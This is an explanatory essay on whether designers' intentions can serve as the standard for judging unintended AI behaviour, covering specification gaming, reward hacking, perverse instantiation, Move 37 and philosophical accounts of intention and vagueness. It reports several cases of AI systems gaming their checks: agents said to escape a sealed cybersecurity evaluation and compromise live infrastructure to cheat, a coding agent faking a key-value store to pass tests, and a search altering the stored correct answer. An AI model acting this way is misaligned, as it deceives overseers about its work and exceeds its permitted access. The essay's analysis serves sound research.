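# Can designers' intentions be the standard for judging unintended AI behaviour?

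## What it means to judge AI behaviour by its designers' intentions

AI designers seldom program the behaviour they want step by step. They set a goal, as a numerical reward, a written instruction or a suite of tests, and a training process or software agent searches for a way to meet it. Sometimes the search finds behaviour that meets the stated goal but that the designers still regard as a failure. AI researchers call such behaviour unintended. The designers are applying the intention standard. By this standard, behaviour that meets the stated goal is a failure if it goes against what the designers intended.

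The worry that a request will be fulfilled literally, but not as intended, is much older than AI. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot interrupt "had better be quite sure" that it is the purpose they really desire. Gabriel (2020) quotes this line in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* when discussing what AI should align with. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, the Berkeley computer scientists Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) judge software agents in the same way. Their cases include agents that in July 2026 escaped the sealed environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised live infrastructure in an attempt to cheat on the evaluation.

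### The four parts of the judgement

Applying the standard requires a goal in someone's mind, a specification, a behaviour, and a comparison of the behaviour with the goal. The specification is everything the designers give the system to convey the goal, including the reward function (the formula that scores behaviour during training), instructions, examples, tests, and the environment the system operates in.

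One case in Krentsel and colleagues has all four parts. Developers asked a coding agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent increased throughput sixfold and passed every correctness test. But the benchmark's values were predictable, so the program regenerated them as needed and stored nothing. The agent did not identify this shortcut as a problem. The written requirements did not say that a store must keep the values its clients supply, because hardly anyone would think to write that down.

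In their notation, an evaluator E accepts a program P when E(P, R, M) = pass, where R is the recorded requirements and M is a model of the conditions in which the program will run. By their definitions, the formula cannot include the intent I of the people responsible, because intent "has no authoritative recorded form" and any statement of it becomes another entry in R. Anyone can read the requirements and log the behaviour, but the goal that the judgement depends on can be known only through what people say, do and accept.

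*A logical framework to model software development by multiple agents* (2022) contrasts developers, who revise a program when it disagrees with its specification, with scientists, who revise a theory when it disagrees with the world. Roughly the same relation holds between specifications and intentions, so a specification that doesn't match its designers' intentions is the thing to revise. The key-value store passed its tests, so the fix starts with the requirements and the tests. Calling the behaviour a failure therefore leaves open whether the fault lies with the system or with the people who specified its task.

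### The Lego block

The plainest case is a robot arm that Popov and colleagues (2017) trained to stack one Lego brick on another in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe how the training went wrong in *Specification gaming*, a post from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The designers wanted a red block on top of a blue one, so they rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent was not touching the block. The measure looks reasonable, because stacking the block raises its bottom face. But the agent earned the reward by flipping the red block over so that its bottom face pointed upwards, which was easier than lifting the block and placing it on the blue one.

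The appendix to Popov and colleagues' paper shows clearly that the designers wanted the first brick stacked on the second, not left upside down on the table. It defines a point just above the second brick where the centre of the first should end up, and a virtual box for judging whether the stack is in place. It also describes two shaping terms, extra rewards for partial progress, which guide the hand to the first brick and the first brick to the second.

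Krakovna and colleagues also say that a fuller specification than the height measure would require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The first condition alone rules out the flip. It is easy to omit because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

The verdict still depends on the goal against which someone judges the behaviour. Researchers who use Atari games as a benchmark want to know whether an algorithm can find a high-scoring strategy, and Krakovna and colleagues accept that for this purpose it does not matter whether the agent exploits a loophole. By that standard the flip is a success for the algorithm, but it is a failure for someone who wants blocks stacked. Because the behaviour and the reward are the same in both assessments, they are not enough to determine the verdict.

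### Names for the failure

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. He defines it as a case where a system finds a way to meet the criteria of its final goal that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined ...". In *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, Wolf-Brenner argues that the word "intention" is too ambiguous to support this definition.

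Bostrom's best-known illustration is a superintelligent system that has the goal of making people smile and paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the system stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. In a passage reproduced in a summary on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, Bostrom adds that such a system might understand that its programmers meant something else, but its final goal would still be the one they wrote. So a perverse instantiation need not involve any misunderstanding, and a behaviour can fail the standard whatever the system knows about its designers' intentions.

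Machine-learning researchers more often use the term "specification gaming", which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". "Reward hacking" is a near-synonym, though strictly it concerns the reward used in training. Bostrom's definition is slightly different because it concerns reaching the goal in a way that violates an intention, rather than failing to achieve the intended outcome. Flipping the block is a failure under both definitions. This report uses "goal-satisfaction failure" for both, meaning behaviour that meets the specification but does not achieve the intended outcome.

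A vocabulary due to Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini (2018) puts the same structure into three levels:

- The ideal specification is a perfect description of what the designer wishes.
- The design specification is the objective the designer actually implements.
- The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

For the Lego arm, the ideal specification is a red block on a blue one, the design specification is a high bottom face on the red block, and the revealed specification, as far as anyone could tell from watching, is a high bottom face reached by the easiest route. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) uses this scheme to define misspecification as the gap between the ideal and design specifications, and describes the ideal specification as "what the designer intended".

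That gloss treats the designers' actual state of mind as though it were already a complete specification, which assumes much of what critics of the standard deny. A perfect description has an answer for every case by definition, but a person's intention may not. LawAI's *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, which applies the scheme to legal rules, aptly describes the ideal specification as hypothetical. The assumption does no harm in the Lego block example, because the designers' intention covers the one question that matters there.

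### Failures of goal and failures of skill

Unintended behaviour often involves no loophole and can result from a simple mistake. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, imagines a system whose designer intends it to make money on the stock market, but which loses money because it wrongly predicts whether a stock will rise or fall. The designer did not intend the loss, but the system was pursuing the intended goal. Carlsmith reserves "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. He compares the mistaken system to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and a misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company.

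The specification gives a rough test for telling the two kinds of failure apart. A trading system that loses money and a robot arm that drops the brick both score badly on the measures their designers set, while an arm that flips the brick scores well. Goal-satisfaction failures like the last are therefore harder to notice from inside the process, where a rising score looks like success.

The test is rough for several reasons. A trained system can pick up an objective that differs from the one its designers rewarded and pursue it skilfully in situations unlike its training. Kenton and colleagues discuss this possibility as inner alignment. Carlsmith would call the resulting behaviour misaligned even if it also scored badly on the specification. He also doubts that the distinction between objectives and competence is always deep. If the trading system's false beliefs about prices stayed the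 same, its designer would prefer it to be trying to lose money. Calling its objective fine therefore relies on a common-sense reading of the combination of objectives and abilities that the designer had in mind.

Krentsel and colleagues also distinguish cases by why the bad behaviour is there. Suppose a program contains a race, a bug in which concurrent processes interfere with one another depending on timing. If the tests simply miss it, the evaluator has merely accepted a bad program. But suppose a coding agent removed the locks that prevent such interference because the program then ran faster, and the tests left out the workload that would expose the damage. Krentsel and colleagues call this reward hacking because the violation itself raised the score. Their definition is narrower than DeepMind's, which has no such causal condition.

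### What an intention is

All these definitions rely on the word "intention" without explaining it. Philosophers have described an intention as a commitment to a plan, whose content is what the person is committed to doing or bringing about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), intention is "not merely predominant desire", because a person who intends to do something has, in a sense, finished deliberating about whether to do it. Bratman (1987) developed the best-known version of this view, in which intentions are elements of partial plans that organise a person's activities over time and with other people. Because these plans are partial, someone can settle on building a stacking robot and leave most of the details for later. Gabriel infers that an AI system operating at speed could face choices for which its principal's explicit intentions give only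 incomplete guidance.

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, argues that an intention is a desire paired with a belief rather than a separate kind of commitment. If he is right, intending and wanting are less distinct. The intention standard could still work, because a desire paired with a belief has content, and an evaluator can compare that content with the behaviour.

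On either account, it helps to distinguish intentions from wishes and instructions. A wish involves no plan. The Lego researchers may have wished for an arm that could also fold laundry, but its inability to do so doesn't conflict with anything they intended. An instruction is given to the system to convey an intention, so it belongs to the specification. The system can follow an instruction without fulfilling the intention behind it, as happened when Midas's instruction was carried out to the letter.

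People expect many results that they do not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man whose job is to pump water into the cistern of a house and who keeps pumping after he realises that the water is poisoned. He expects to poison the inhabitants without intending to, although according to the entry he still poisons them *intentionally*. Similarly, a company that releases a chatbot knowing that it will sometimes invent facts expects the inventions but does not intend them. Carlsmith sorts comparable cases the same way, though he admits that his sorting is not especially principled.

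A person can also fulfil an intention by accident. Someone who intends to skip breakfast, and then misses it because they forgot, has done what they intended. Likewise, an arm that knocks the red block onto the blue one by luck fulfils its designers' intention if they intended only that the block end up there. If they meant to build an arm that stacks reliably, one lucky knock does not fulfil the intention, so what counts as success depends on how much the intention includes.

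### Intentions among other targets

The designers' intentions are one of several things against which someone could judge a system. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, mostly with a single person and a single system in mind:

1. Instructions: the system does what the person tells it to do.
2. Expressed intentions: it does what the person intends it to do.
3. Revealed preferences: it does what the person's behaviour shows they prefer.
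4. Informed preferences: it does what the person would want if rational and informed.
5. Interest or well-being: it does what is objectively best for the person.
6. Values: it does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this.

Designers' intentions are one step removed from their literal instructions. Gabriel illustrates the reason for taking that step with CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent trained to maximise its score circled endlessly and never finished the race. An agent that followed its designers' intentions would avoid this failure. But following intentions demands much more of the system, which may need a working grasp of language, culture and institutions to see what an instruction implies.

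Behaviour can be observed, unlike intentions, but revealed preferences still don't identify what a person was aiming at, because any stretch of observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. Behaviour is also a poor guide to what people want in emergencies and other situations they rarely face. The remaining targets are what the person would want on reflection, what is good for them, and what is right. These correct what the person wants or set it aside.

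Gabriel prefers a principle-based approach that combines several of these targets, partly because intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. This is an objection to obeying intentions, but we can still measure behaviour against them. If someone builds a system to defraud employers with fabricated job applications and it works exactly as planned, it meets the intention standard, however bad the result. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes the broad challenge of making AI go well from the narrower one of making systems behave as their designers intend. The narrower challenge makes sense only if the designers intend something definite and other people can find out what it is.

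Critics doubt that designers' intentions can serve as the standard, for three reasons. Intentions are vague, so they may not settle whether a particular outcome fits them. A modern system also has many makers, who may have wanted different things. And where the designers never considered a case, the standard has to appeal to what they would have intended, which may have no definite answer.

None of these objections applies to the Lego case, so the case does not answer them. "On top of" is vague about, for example, how far the red block may overhang, but every reasonable way of making it precise excludes a block lying upside down beside the other one. The people on the project shared one simple aim, and the setting, two bricks within reach of an arm, was the one they had planned for. The case does refute the sweeping claim that an underspecified goal leaves nothing to violate, because the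 reward was underspecified and the intention behind it was still clear enough for the flip to violate it. Whether intentions stay that clear when tasks are open-ended and the solutions are new is much less certain. Krakovna and colleagues, who have no doubts about the flip, place good and bad surprises on a single spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to distinguish between them.

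## Whether designers can intend a solution they did not foresee

A move in the board game Go is at the good end of the spectrum on which Krakovna and colleagues place surprising solutions. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, trained partly by reinforcement learning, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in four games out of five. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who work on them, and on this one it quotes David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant and helped AlphaGo win the game.

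Nobody at DeepMind foresaw Move 37 when they built AlphaGo. This is a problem for the intention standard if only intended behaviour counts as success.

### The argument from discovery

Wolf-Brenner turns the problem into an argument against Bostrom's idea of perverse instantiation. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People use AI to find ways of reaching a goal that they do not already know.
2. Nobody can intend a particular way of reaching a goal before knowing what it is.
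3. So the ways that AI discovers are unintended.
4. If unintended ways of reaching a goal are failures, most of what AI discovers is a failure.

Wolf-Brenner thinks Bostrom's definition is faulty because it leads to the absurd conclusion that Move 37 was a failure. In effect, he argues that if the programmers' intentions cover only the goal, a system that paralyses people's faces into smiles has done what they intended, but if their intentions also cover the method, every new method is unintended.

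He supports the second step with a simulated mouse that learns to find food in a maze and avoid traps. Its programmers choose every action it can take, but not the order in which it takes them. With three actions chained together up to ten times, Wolf-Brenner counts "well over 500" combinations and concludes that some of them would never have occurred to the programmers. The true figure is much larger. There are 3 sequences of one action, 9 of two, 27 of three and so on, which gives

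$$3 + 3^2 + \dots + 3^{10} = \frac{3^{11}-3}{2} = 88{,}572.$$

(If the order of the actions made no difference there would be only 285, so 500 isn't a good estimate on that reading either.)

The size of the space probably doesn't matter, although the larger number seems to help his case. A programmer who spent one second on each sequence would get through all 88,572 in about 25 hours. She would then have foreseen every possible sequence, but her intentions for the mouse would not have changed. The sequences that lead into traps would still conflict with those intentions, and the ones that lead to food would still fit them.

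Wolf-Brenner's remaining case is a game of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues (2020) set up between two teams of learning agents in a simulated room with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in. The seekers eventually learned to get on top of a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which the researchers had not anticipated. Wolf-Brenner points out that the goal was clear throughout. The surprise came from the range of possible actions in that environment, which was too large for anyone to grasp beforehand.

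### Unanticipated and unintended

The argument goes wrong between its third and fourth steps, because "the designers did not intend this solution" does not imply "this solution goes against what the designers intended". The first claim is true whenever the designers had no intention that the system use that solution. This holds for almost everything AlphaGo did, including thousands of moves that surprised nobody. The second claim requires that the designers intended something incompatible with the system's using that solution. Bostrom's definition covers solutions that *violate* the programmers' intentions, so it needs the second claim, but Move 37 supports only the first.

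It is easy to move from one claim to the other because people often use "unintended" to mean "unexpected". In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about the *unanticipated* consequences of purposive action. He later used "unintended" as a synonym, and "unintended consequences" has since become the usual phrase. Wolf-Brenner himself suspects that "unintended" and "unanticipated" have been conflated, and he proposes that researchers look into it. He also accepts that a method can be new to its designers without being unintended.

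The formal work on reward hacking already keeps surprise out of the matter. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) adopts a framing from Skalse and colleagues (2022), who compare the proxy reward used in training with the true objective that the designers intend. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the scores that a policy π, a complete way of behaving, earns on each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

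$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In other words, moving from π to π′ raises the measured score and lowers the one that matters. The formula does not include anyone's expectations. If AlphaGo's reward was for winning and its designers wanted it to win, the two scores always rise and fall together, so even a strange-looking move cannot be a hack.

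The definition takes the intended objective as given, so it cannot show that designers have one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* notes that researchers have mostly catalogued cases of specification gaming by observation, after a system has found the shortcut. The paper instead builds an environment with a deliberate gap between the proxy and the true objective. This is a sound way to test a remedy, and it also shows that designers can fix an intention before the behaviour occurs, at least when the whole environment is a small grid.

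Distinguishing "unintended" from "unanticipated" does not fully answer Wolf-Brenner, however. Social scientists who insist on Merton's distinction may still say that an unanticipated result must be unintended, because people cannot aim at what they do not expect. This is Wolf-Brenner's second step again, and it implies that Move 37, though not a failure, was no more intended than a lucky accident. That also seems wrong, because DeepMind built AlphaGo to find strong moves and Move 37 was one.

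### Intending a kind of result

Carlsmith writes in a footnote that AlphaGo's designers did not foresee its every move but still intended its high-quality play "at some higher level". People often have intentions like this. Someone solving a crossword intends to write in the correct word before she knows which word it is, and she fulfils that intention when she finds the word and writes it in. Philosophers would say that she intends the answer *de dicto*, under the description "the correct word", and does not yet intend any particular word. This is what one should expect if, as Bratman holds, intentions are partial plans. In AlphaGo's case, the program filled in the rest of the designers' plan.

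The second step of the argument is therefore true of Move 37 described as "a shoulder hit on the fifth line", but false of it described as "a strong move". Designers can both search for a solution and intend it, unless intending it requires them to specify exactly what they will find.

It is hard to know how general a higher-level description of an intention should be. "Get a high reward" describes what the Lego researchers wanted, and flipping the brick fits it. "Win at hide-and-seek" covers box-surfing. If an evaluator can always choose a description general enough to cover the behaviour, nothing will violate an intention, and the standard will be useless in the opposite way from the one Wolf-Brenner feared. Even for AlphaGo, "win" is too general, since it would cover a program that won by crashing the opponent's clock. Wolf-Brenner describes the goal as winning by the rules. The intention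 has to include some limits on means, which raises the question of where those limits come from when nobody has written them down.

### Limits on means that nobody stated

The limits in Go come from rules much older than AlphaGo, and Move 37 complied with all of them. It broke only the conventions of good play, which describe what had worked for people so far. The move was legal whether or not DeepMind's researchers approved of it, and at first they could not tell whether it was any good. Marc Lanctot, who watched from the London office, told Dharna and colleagues that the co-worker explaining the match paused, taken aback, and that the room spent the next hour or two uncertain about how the game would unfold. The move fitted the researchers' intention as much during that time as it did afterwards.

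Hide-and-seek in a simulator has no rulebook of this sort. The physics engine is the nearest thing to one, and it allowed box-surfing. An agent could push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground, so an agent standing on a box could take the box with it. The researchers had chosen to let agents move that way, though presumably without box-surfing in mind. The hiders found a flaw too. They could force a ramp through the wall by pushing it into the corner of the play area at just the right angle, and the seekers could then no longer use it.

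Baker and colleagues thought box-surfing broke a limit, since they describe it as exploiting the physics engine in an unintended way. Dharna and colleagues say the researchers wanted strategies that a person might try and that didn't use flaws in the physics. But both descriptions were written after box-surfing had appeared. Krakovna and colleagues say that in such cases the false assumptions are often details that never occurred to the designer. An assumption that never occurred to anyone is hard to call an intention. The researchers took it for granted, rather than decided, that a box would stay put under the agent standing on it.

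A solution can break its designers' assumptions without being a failure. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual quantum optics experiments from the equipment in his laboratory and looked for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles. He gave it two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible joint states, and assumed that it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. It found a state with ten. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn worked out that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s, in which it is undetermined which crystal the photons came from. Nobody had connected this technique with this kind of entanglement before. He and his colleagues then extended it by hand to many other cases.

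Krenn was as wrong about what his setup allowed as the hide-and-seek researchers were about theirs. The test is whether the designer's purpose depended on the mistaken assumption. Krenn wanted more complex entanglement and got more than he had thought possible, so his purpose was better served without the assumption. On Dharna and colleagues' account, Baker and colleagues wanted tactics like those of people playing with solid objects. That purpose depends on the objects behaving as if they were solid, so box-surfing went against what they intended. Someone who wanted to know how far learning agents will exploit whatever physics they are placed in would have counted it as a result.

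An earlier episode in the same project supports judging the case by the experiment's purpose. At first the play area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away backwards behind it indefinitely. This required no flaw in the physics and was a very effective way to avoid being found. The researchers still enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. The experiment was about what the agents would learn, and a hider that wins every game by leaving has no reason to learn anything else.

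The clearest unstated limit in the collection comes from a nuclear fusion experiment. Researchers from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to hold hot plasma in place with the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a ring-shaped reactor. It kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had not thought possible, but it did so partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it successfully. The project's Martin Riedmiller says the engineers would never have used the coils like that because they knew it was a bad idea mechanically. They therefore had this limit in mind before the controller crossed it, and one could have discovered it by asking them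 in advance.

### Harm that designers foresaw and accepted

Whether the designers foresaw a behaviour and whether it served their aims are separate questions, so there are four combinations.

| | It served the designers' aims | It went against their aims |
|---|---|---|
| They foresaw it | AlphaGo playing strong Go; a robot arm stacking bricks | A harm they thought likely when they deployed the system |
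| They did not foresee it | Move 37; an unfamiliar route through the maze to the food; Krenn's ten-dimensional state | The flipped Lego brick; box-surfing; the strained tokamak coils |

Where a behaviour belongs in the table depends on how it is described. "AlphaGo played a strong move" and "AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line" describe the same event but belong in different boxes. Behaviour doesn't belong in the right-hand column just because the designers would have preferred something else. Carlsmith avoids the word "unwanted" because it covers too much. He might want AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, to play even better, or to make him money on the stock market, but its failure to do so isn't a misdeed.

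The top right-hand box is the hard one. It includes a chatbot whose makers release it knowing that it will sometimes invent facts. Carlsmith considered a more serious case, in which a designer thinks a system is somewhat or highly likely to seek power in ways the designer does not want, but deploys it anyway. With this case in mind, he admitted that his line between intended and unintended was not especially principled.

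Moral philosophers have argued about a similar distinction for centuries. According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm intentionally. In the usual example, one bomber pilot destroys an arms factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, and another kills civilians to break the enemy's morale. A common test is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the harm did not occur. If the civilians were all away, the first pilot's mission would still succeed and the second pilot's would fail, so only the second intended their deaths.

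The test works fairly well for the chatbot. The company would be delighted if the inventions stopped, so they are a side effect. But suppose a video service trains a system to keep people watching, and the system does this by showing them things that make them angry. The anger is unintended at first, because the training process found this method and the company did not choose it. Once the company discovers how the system works and counts on the extra viewing, removing the anger would disrupt its plans. The harm has then moved some way towards being intended, although the system's behaviour has not changed.

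The philosopher Henry Sidgwick proposed a simpler rule, that people intend all the consequences they foresee as certain or probable. The rule has some appeal as a way to hold people responsible, but it would badly undermine the intention standard. Any harm the designers predicted would count as intended, so a company could avoid having a harm classed as a failure just by predicting it.

The narrower notion of intention also has a problem, because not intending an outcome, ¬I(s), is different from intending to prevent it. A harm conflicts with designers' intentions only if they intended to prevent it, and the best evidence of that is what they did about it, such as training the system to avoid the harm or testing for it before release. A company that took such steps intended its chatbot not to invent facts, while one that took none may only have wished that it wouldn't. Judged strictly, the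 careful company's chatbot then fails the standard each time it invents a fact, but the careless company's does not. The standard therefore favours the careless company, which seems to me a more serious difficulty for it than Move 37.

Foresight also comes in degrees and depends on how one describes the event. If one conversation in a million ends in a certain kind of harm, the designers have no reason to expect it in any given conversation, but they should expect about a hundred cases over a hundred million conversations. They foresee the kind of harm without foreseeing any particular instance, much as DeepMind intended strong moves without intending any particular move.

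*Unintended by Design*, which traces the phrase "unintended consequences" back to Merton, argues that people use it in technology design to dismiss ethical and political concerns. A company that released a product knowing it would harm some users can truthfully call the harm unintended, and many listeners will conclude that nobody foresaw it. The intention standard doesn't support that conclusion. It applies to the system's behaviour, and whether the people who released the system took an unreasonable risk is a separate question.

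### Where researchers draw the line

Dharna and colleagues define reward hacking as an agent discovering "an effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Taken literally, the definition fits Move 37, which they place in a chapter on superhuman performance. They clearly mean "unintended" in the stronger sense of going against an intention, and they finish by asking for systems that "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". This distinction adequately separates surprise from failure, but it gives no way to recognise when a system has escaped our intentions.

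Dharna and colleagues sort exploits into those caused by flawed rewards and those caused by environments that leave out a constraint. This does little to show whether designers can intend a solution they did not foresee, because the category sometimes depends on how the researchers fixed the problem. In one StarCraft experiment, agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their army, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so the case counts as a flaw in the environment. Dharna and colleagues say the same behaviour would have gone in the chapter on rewards if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

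For scientific work they offer firmer tests: replication, mathematical proof, physical experiment and expert scrutiny can show whether a surprising result is a discovery or an artefact of how researchers scored it. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an automatic evaluator scores them, produced both. Its programs built larger cap sets, which are collections of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and brought the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound on how big these sets can be. Anyone can check that a set has no three points on a line, whatever DeepMind thinks of it. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, also reports that the search found where the correct answer was stored in memory and altered it to make it easier to match, which would not be a mathematical discovery even if the designers approved of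 it.

In 2002 Bird and Layzell made the same kind of check on a physical device. They used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a circuit that would generate a steady signal, and one circuit scored almost perfectly. When they looked at its output on an oscilloscope, they saw that it was not oscillating stably. The circuit had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these were steady enough over the two milliseconds that the scoring sampled to score well.

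In each of these cases, the researchers' intention determines the question, such as whether a set of points is valid or a circuit oscillates, but the answer doesn't depend on their approval. This makes the judgement much more objective than one would expect from Krakovna and colleagues' remark about having no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones. But it works only where the check covers everything the designers cared about. The tokamak controller passed the obvious test in a real reactor, and the physicists were still right to reject it. Someone had to think of testing for mechanical strain to catch the problem.

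One case in *AI Finds A Way* seems misclassified when judged by the designers' own aims. Simulated walking robots usually have their trial stopped when the torso drops too low. Batra and colleagues (2024) removed that rule to see what gaits their algorithm would find. They wanted variety, including in how much of the time each foot touched the ground, though they thought a value of zero was impossible. The robot fell over and moved along on its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and put it next to box-surfing. But Batra and colleagues were looking for unfamiliar ways of moving, and this was one. The case seems to belong with Krenn's photons, and it was probably included more because it doesn't look like normal walking than because of anything Batra and colleagues intended.

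Judgements about what designers intended depend most on their approval when all the candidate solutions pass every available check. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, trained agents at the games company Electronic Arts to score against the computer-controlled goalkeeper in a development version of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They restricted the agents to actions available on a human player's controller, and had them act only on every fifth frame to rule out superhuman reactions. Twenty ordinary training runs found just two kinds of shot. The researchers then withheld the reward for any shot that was of the same type as one already found and within two metres of it, and the agents found a much wider range. Six of their strategies matched exploits that human playtesters had found by hand.

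Other strategies might be good ways to score. A goal counts under both the reward and the rules of hockey whether it comes from an exploit or a good strategy, so a playtester has to watch and decide which it was. Fuchs and colleagues say that exploits look so different that they are "hard to define before first seeing them".

The playtester may be recognising shots that defeat an aim the studio had all along, perhaps that the goalkeeper should be a believable opponent, rather than creating the standard with her verdict. An editor can likewise spot a bad sentence without having a list of all the bad sentences. If so, playtesters who knew that aim and judged the same clips separately should mostly agree, and one of them could be mistaken. If they disagreed widely, there would be little reason to think that a prior intention determined which verdicts were right. Wolf-Brenner proposes similar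 research into which cases people would call perverse instantiations when an AI, a human or another animal reaches a goal in an unintended way. He hopes it would show whether people judge machines more harshly for doing the same thing.

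## Vague goals and the range of outcomes they allow

In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent system satisfies the goal "Make us smile" by paralysing people's faces. Wolf-Brenner points to three gaps in this goal. People could disagree about what counts as a smile. The programmers have not settled whether the system should maximise the number of smiles, their duration or their intensity. The meaning of "us" depends on context, and a system that missed the context might produce many smiling corpses. He concludes that the programmers formulated the goal vaguely, not that the system found a loophole, and he asks how anyone can speak of a violation of intentions when the goal left so much room for interpretation.

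This objection is more fundamental than the argument from discovery, which concerned only the means to a goal. If the programmers' intention was as vague as their words, the paralysed faces may not have conflicted with any definite intention.

### A sandwich for a vegetarian

Wolf-Brenner supports the objection with a comparison. A vegetarian asks a friend for a sandwich, and the friend, who doesn't know about the diet, makes one with ham and cheese. Wolf-Brenner doubts that the friend has violated the vegetarian's intentions, and he firmly believes that we should not blame someone who "only knew half of what was truly expected of him".

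The friend is not at fault, at least if there was no reason to ask about meat, but that doesn't show that the sandwich was compatible with what the vegetarian intended. Fault depends on what the friend knew or should have found out, while compatibility depends only on what is in the sandwich and what the vegetarian meant to eat. The friend will presumably apologise and make another one, which would be strange if the ham sandwich fitted the vegetarian's intention. Wolf-Brenner in effect concedes this by saying that the friend knew half of what was expected, since that implies there was another half.

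He may be using "violate" to mean disobeying something one has been told. In that sense, neither the friend nor the system that paralysed people's faces violated anything. The intention standard needs only the weaker idea of behaviour going against an intention. Wolf-Brenner's conclusion is again about fault, since he writes that we would not be justified in declaring our creation at fault when everything it does is directed at what it knows of our intentions. Bostrom could accept this and still worry about a system that paralyses people's faces.

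The comparison also confuses a vague request with a vague intention. Suppose the friend makes the same ham sandwich for two other people who, like the vegetarian, asked for "a sandwich". One is an omnivore who had no particular filling in mind. The other has been cutting down on meat but has never decided whether that rules out ham at a friend's house. The ham goes against the vegetarian's intention but not the omnivore's, and for the person cutting down on meat there may be no answer. All three made the same request, so the vagueness of a request cannot show whether the intention behind it was vague.

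The case of the paralysed faces seems similar to that of the vegetarian's sandwich. The programmers didn't specify that people should smile because they are pleased, but they would hardly have been undecided about it. They are much more likely to have been undecided about whether they wanted many short smiles or fewer long ones, as the undecided person was about ham.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a better example of a goal that probably has no complete intention behind it. A paperclip company tells a superintelligent system to maximise paperclips, and Petersen asks whether that includes staples, C-clamps, simulated paperclips, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips that would snap in use. Probably nobody at the company has a view about most of these. But the company certainly has a view about another case he raises, in which nobody could ever use the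 paperclips because the system is turning all the paper and all the people into more of them.

### Three accounts of vagueness

Philosophers have long argued about what makes a case borderline. The usual example is a heap of sand that loses one grain at a time, with no obvious grain whose removal stops it being a heap. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply three accounts of vagueness to AI safety. They think people in the field disagree about what "safe" means without noticing that they also disagree about what kind of disagreement it is. They write about the specification of systems in general, but the accounts apply equally well to designers' intentions. A borderline case there would be a system that tries to make people smile but tells jokes so feeble that people smile only out of politeness.

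According to epistemicism, every property has a sharp boundary, even if nobody knows where it lies. There is an exact number of grains that makes a heap. Likewise, a polite smile either counts or does not, and an evaluator who cannot tell needs more information. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with preference learning, in which a system observes people's behaviour and choices to work out what they want. They object that the relevant behaviour may be hard to observe, or that observing it may amount to surveillance. Another difficulty is that an epistemicist has to say the programmers' intention already included or excluded polite smiles, although nothing the programmers thought, said or did drew the line.

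Ontic incomparabilism is the view that no such line exists. On this view, even someone who knew everything about the universe would have no grounds for saying that a heap begins at any particular number of grains. Likewise, an evaluator with a full record of the programmers' thoughts would have no grounds for a verdict on the polite smiles, and should not give one. Dobbe and colleagues link this view to value pluralism, which holds that no single scheme can capture everything people value, and to refusal, in which people reject a specification as unsuitable. For example, people who did not want a machine working on their facial expressions might reject "make us smile" altogether. Dobbe and colleagues leave open whether refusal can lead to anything more just without other kinds of feedback.

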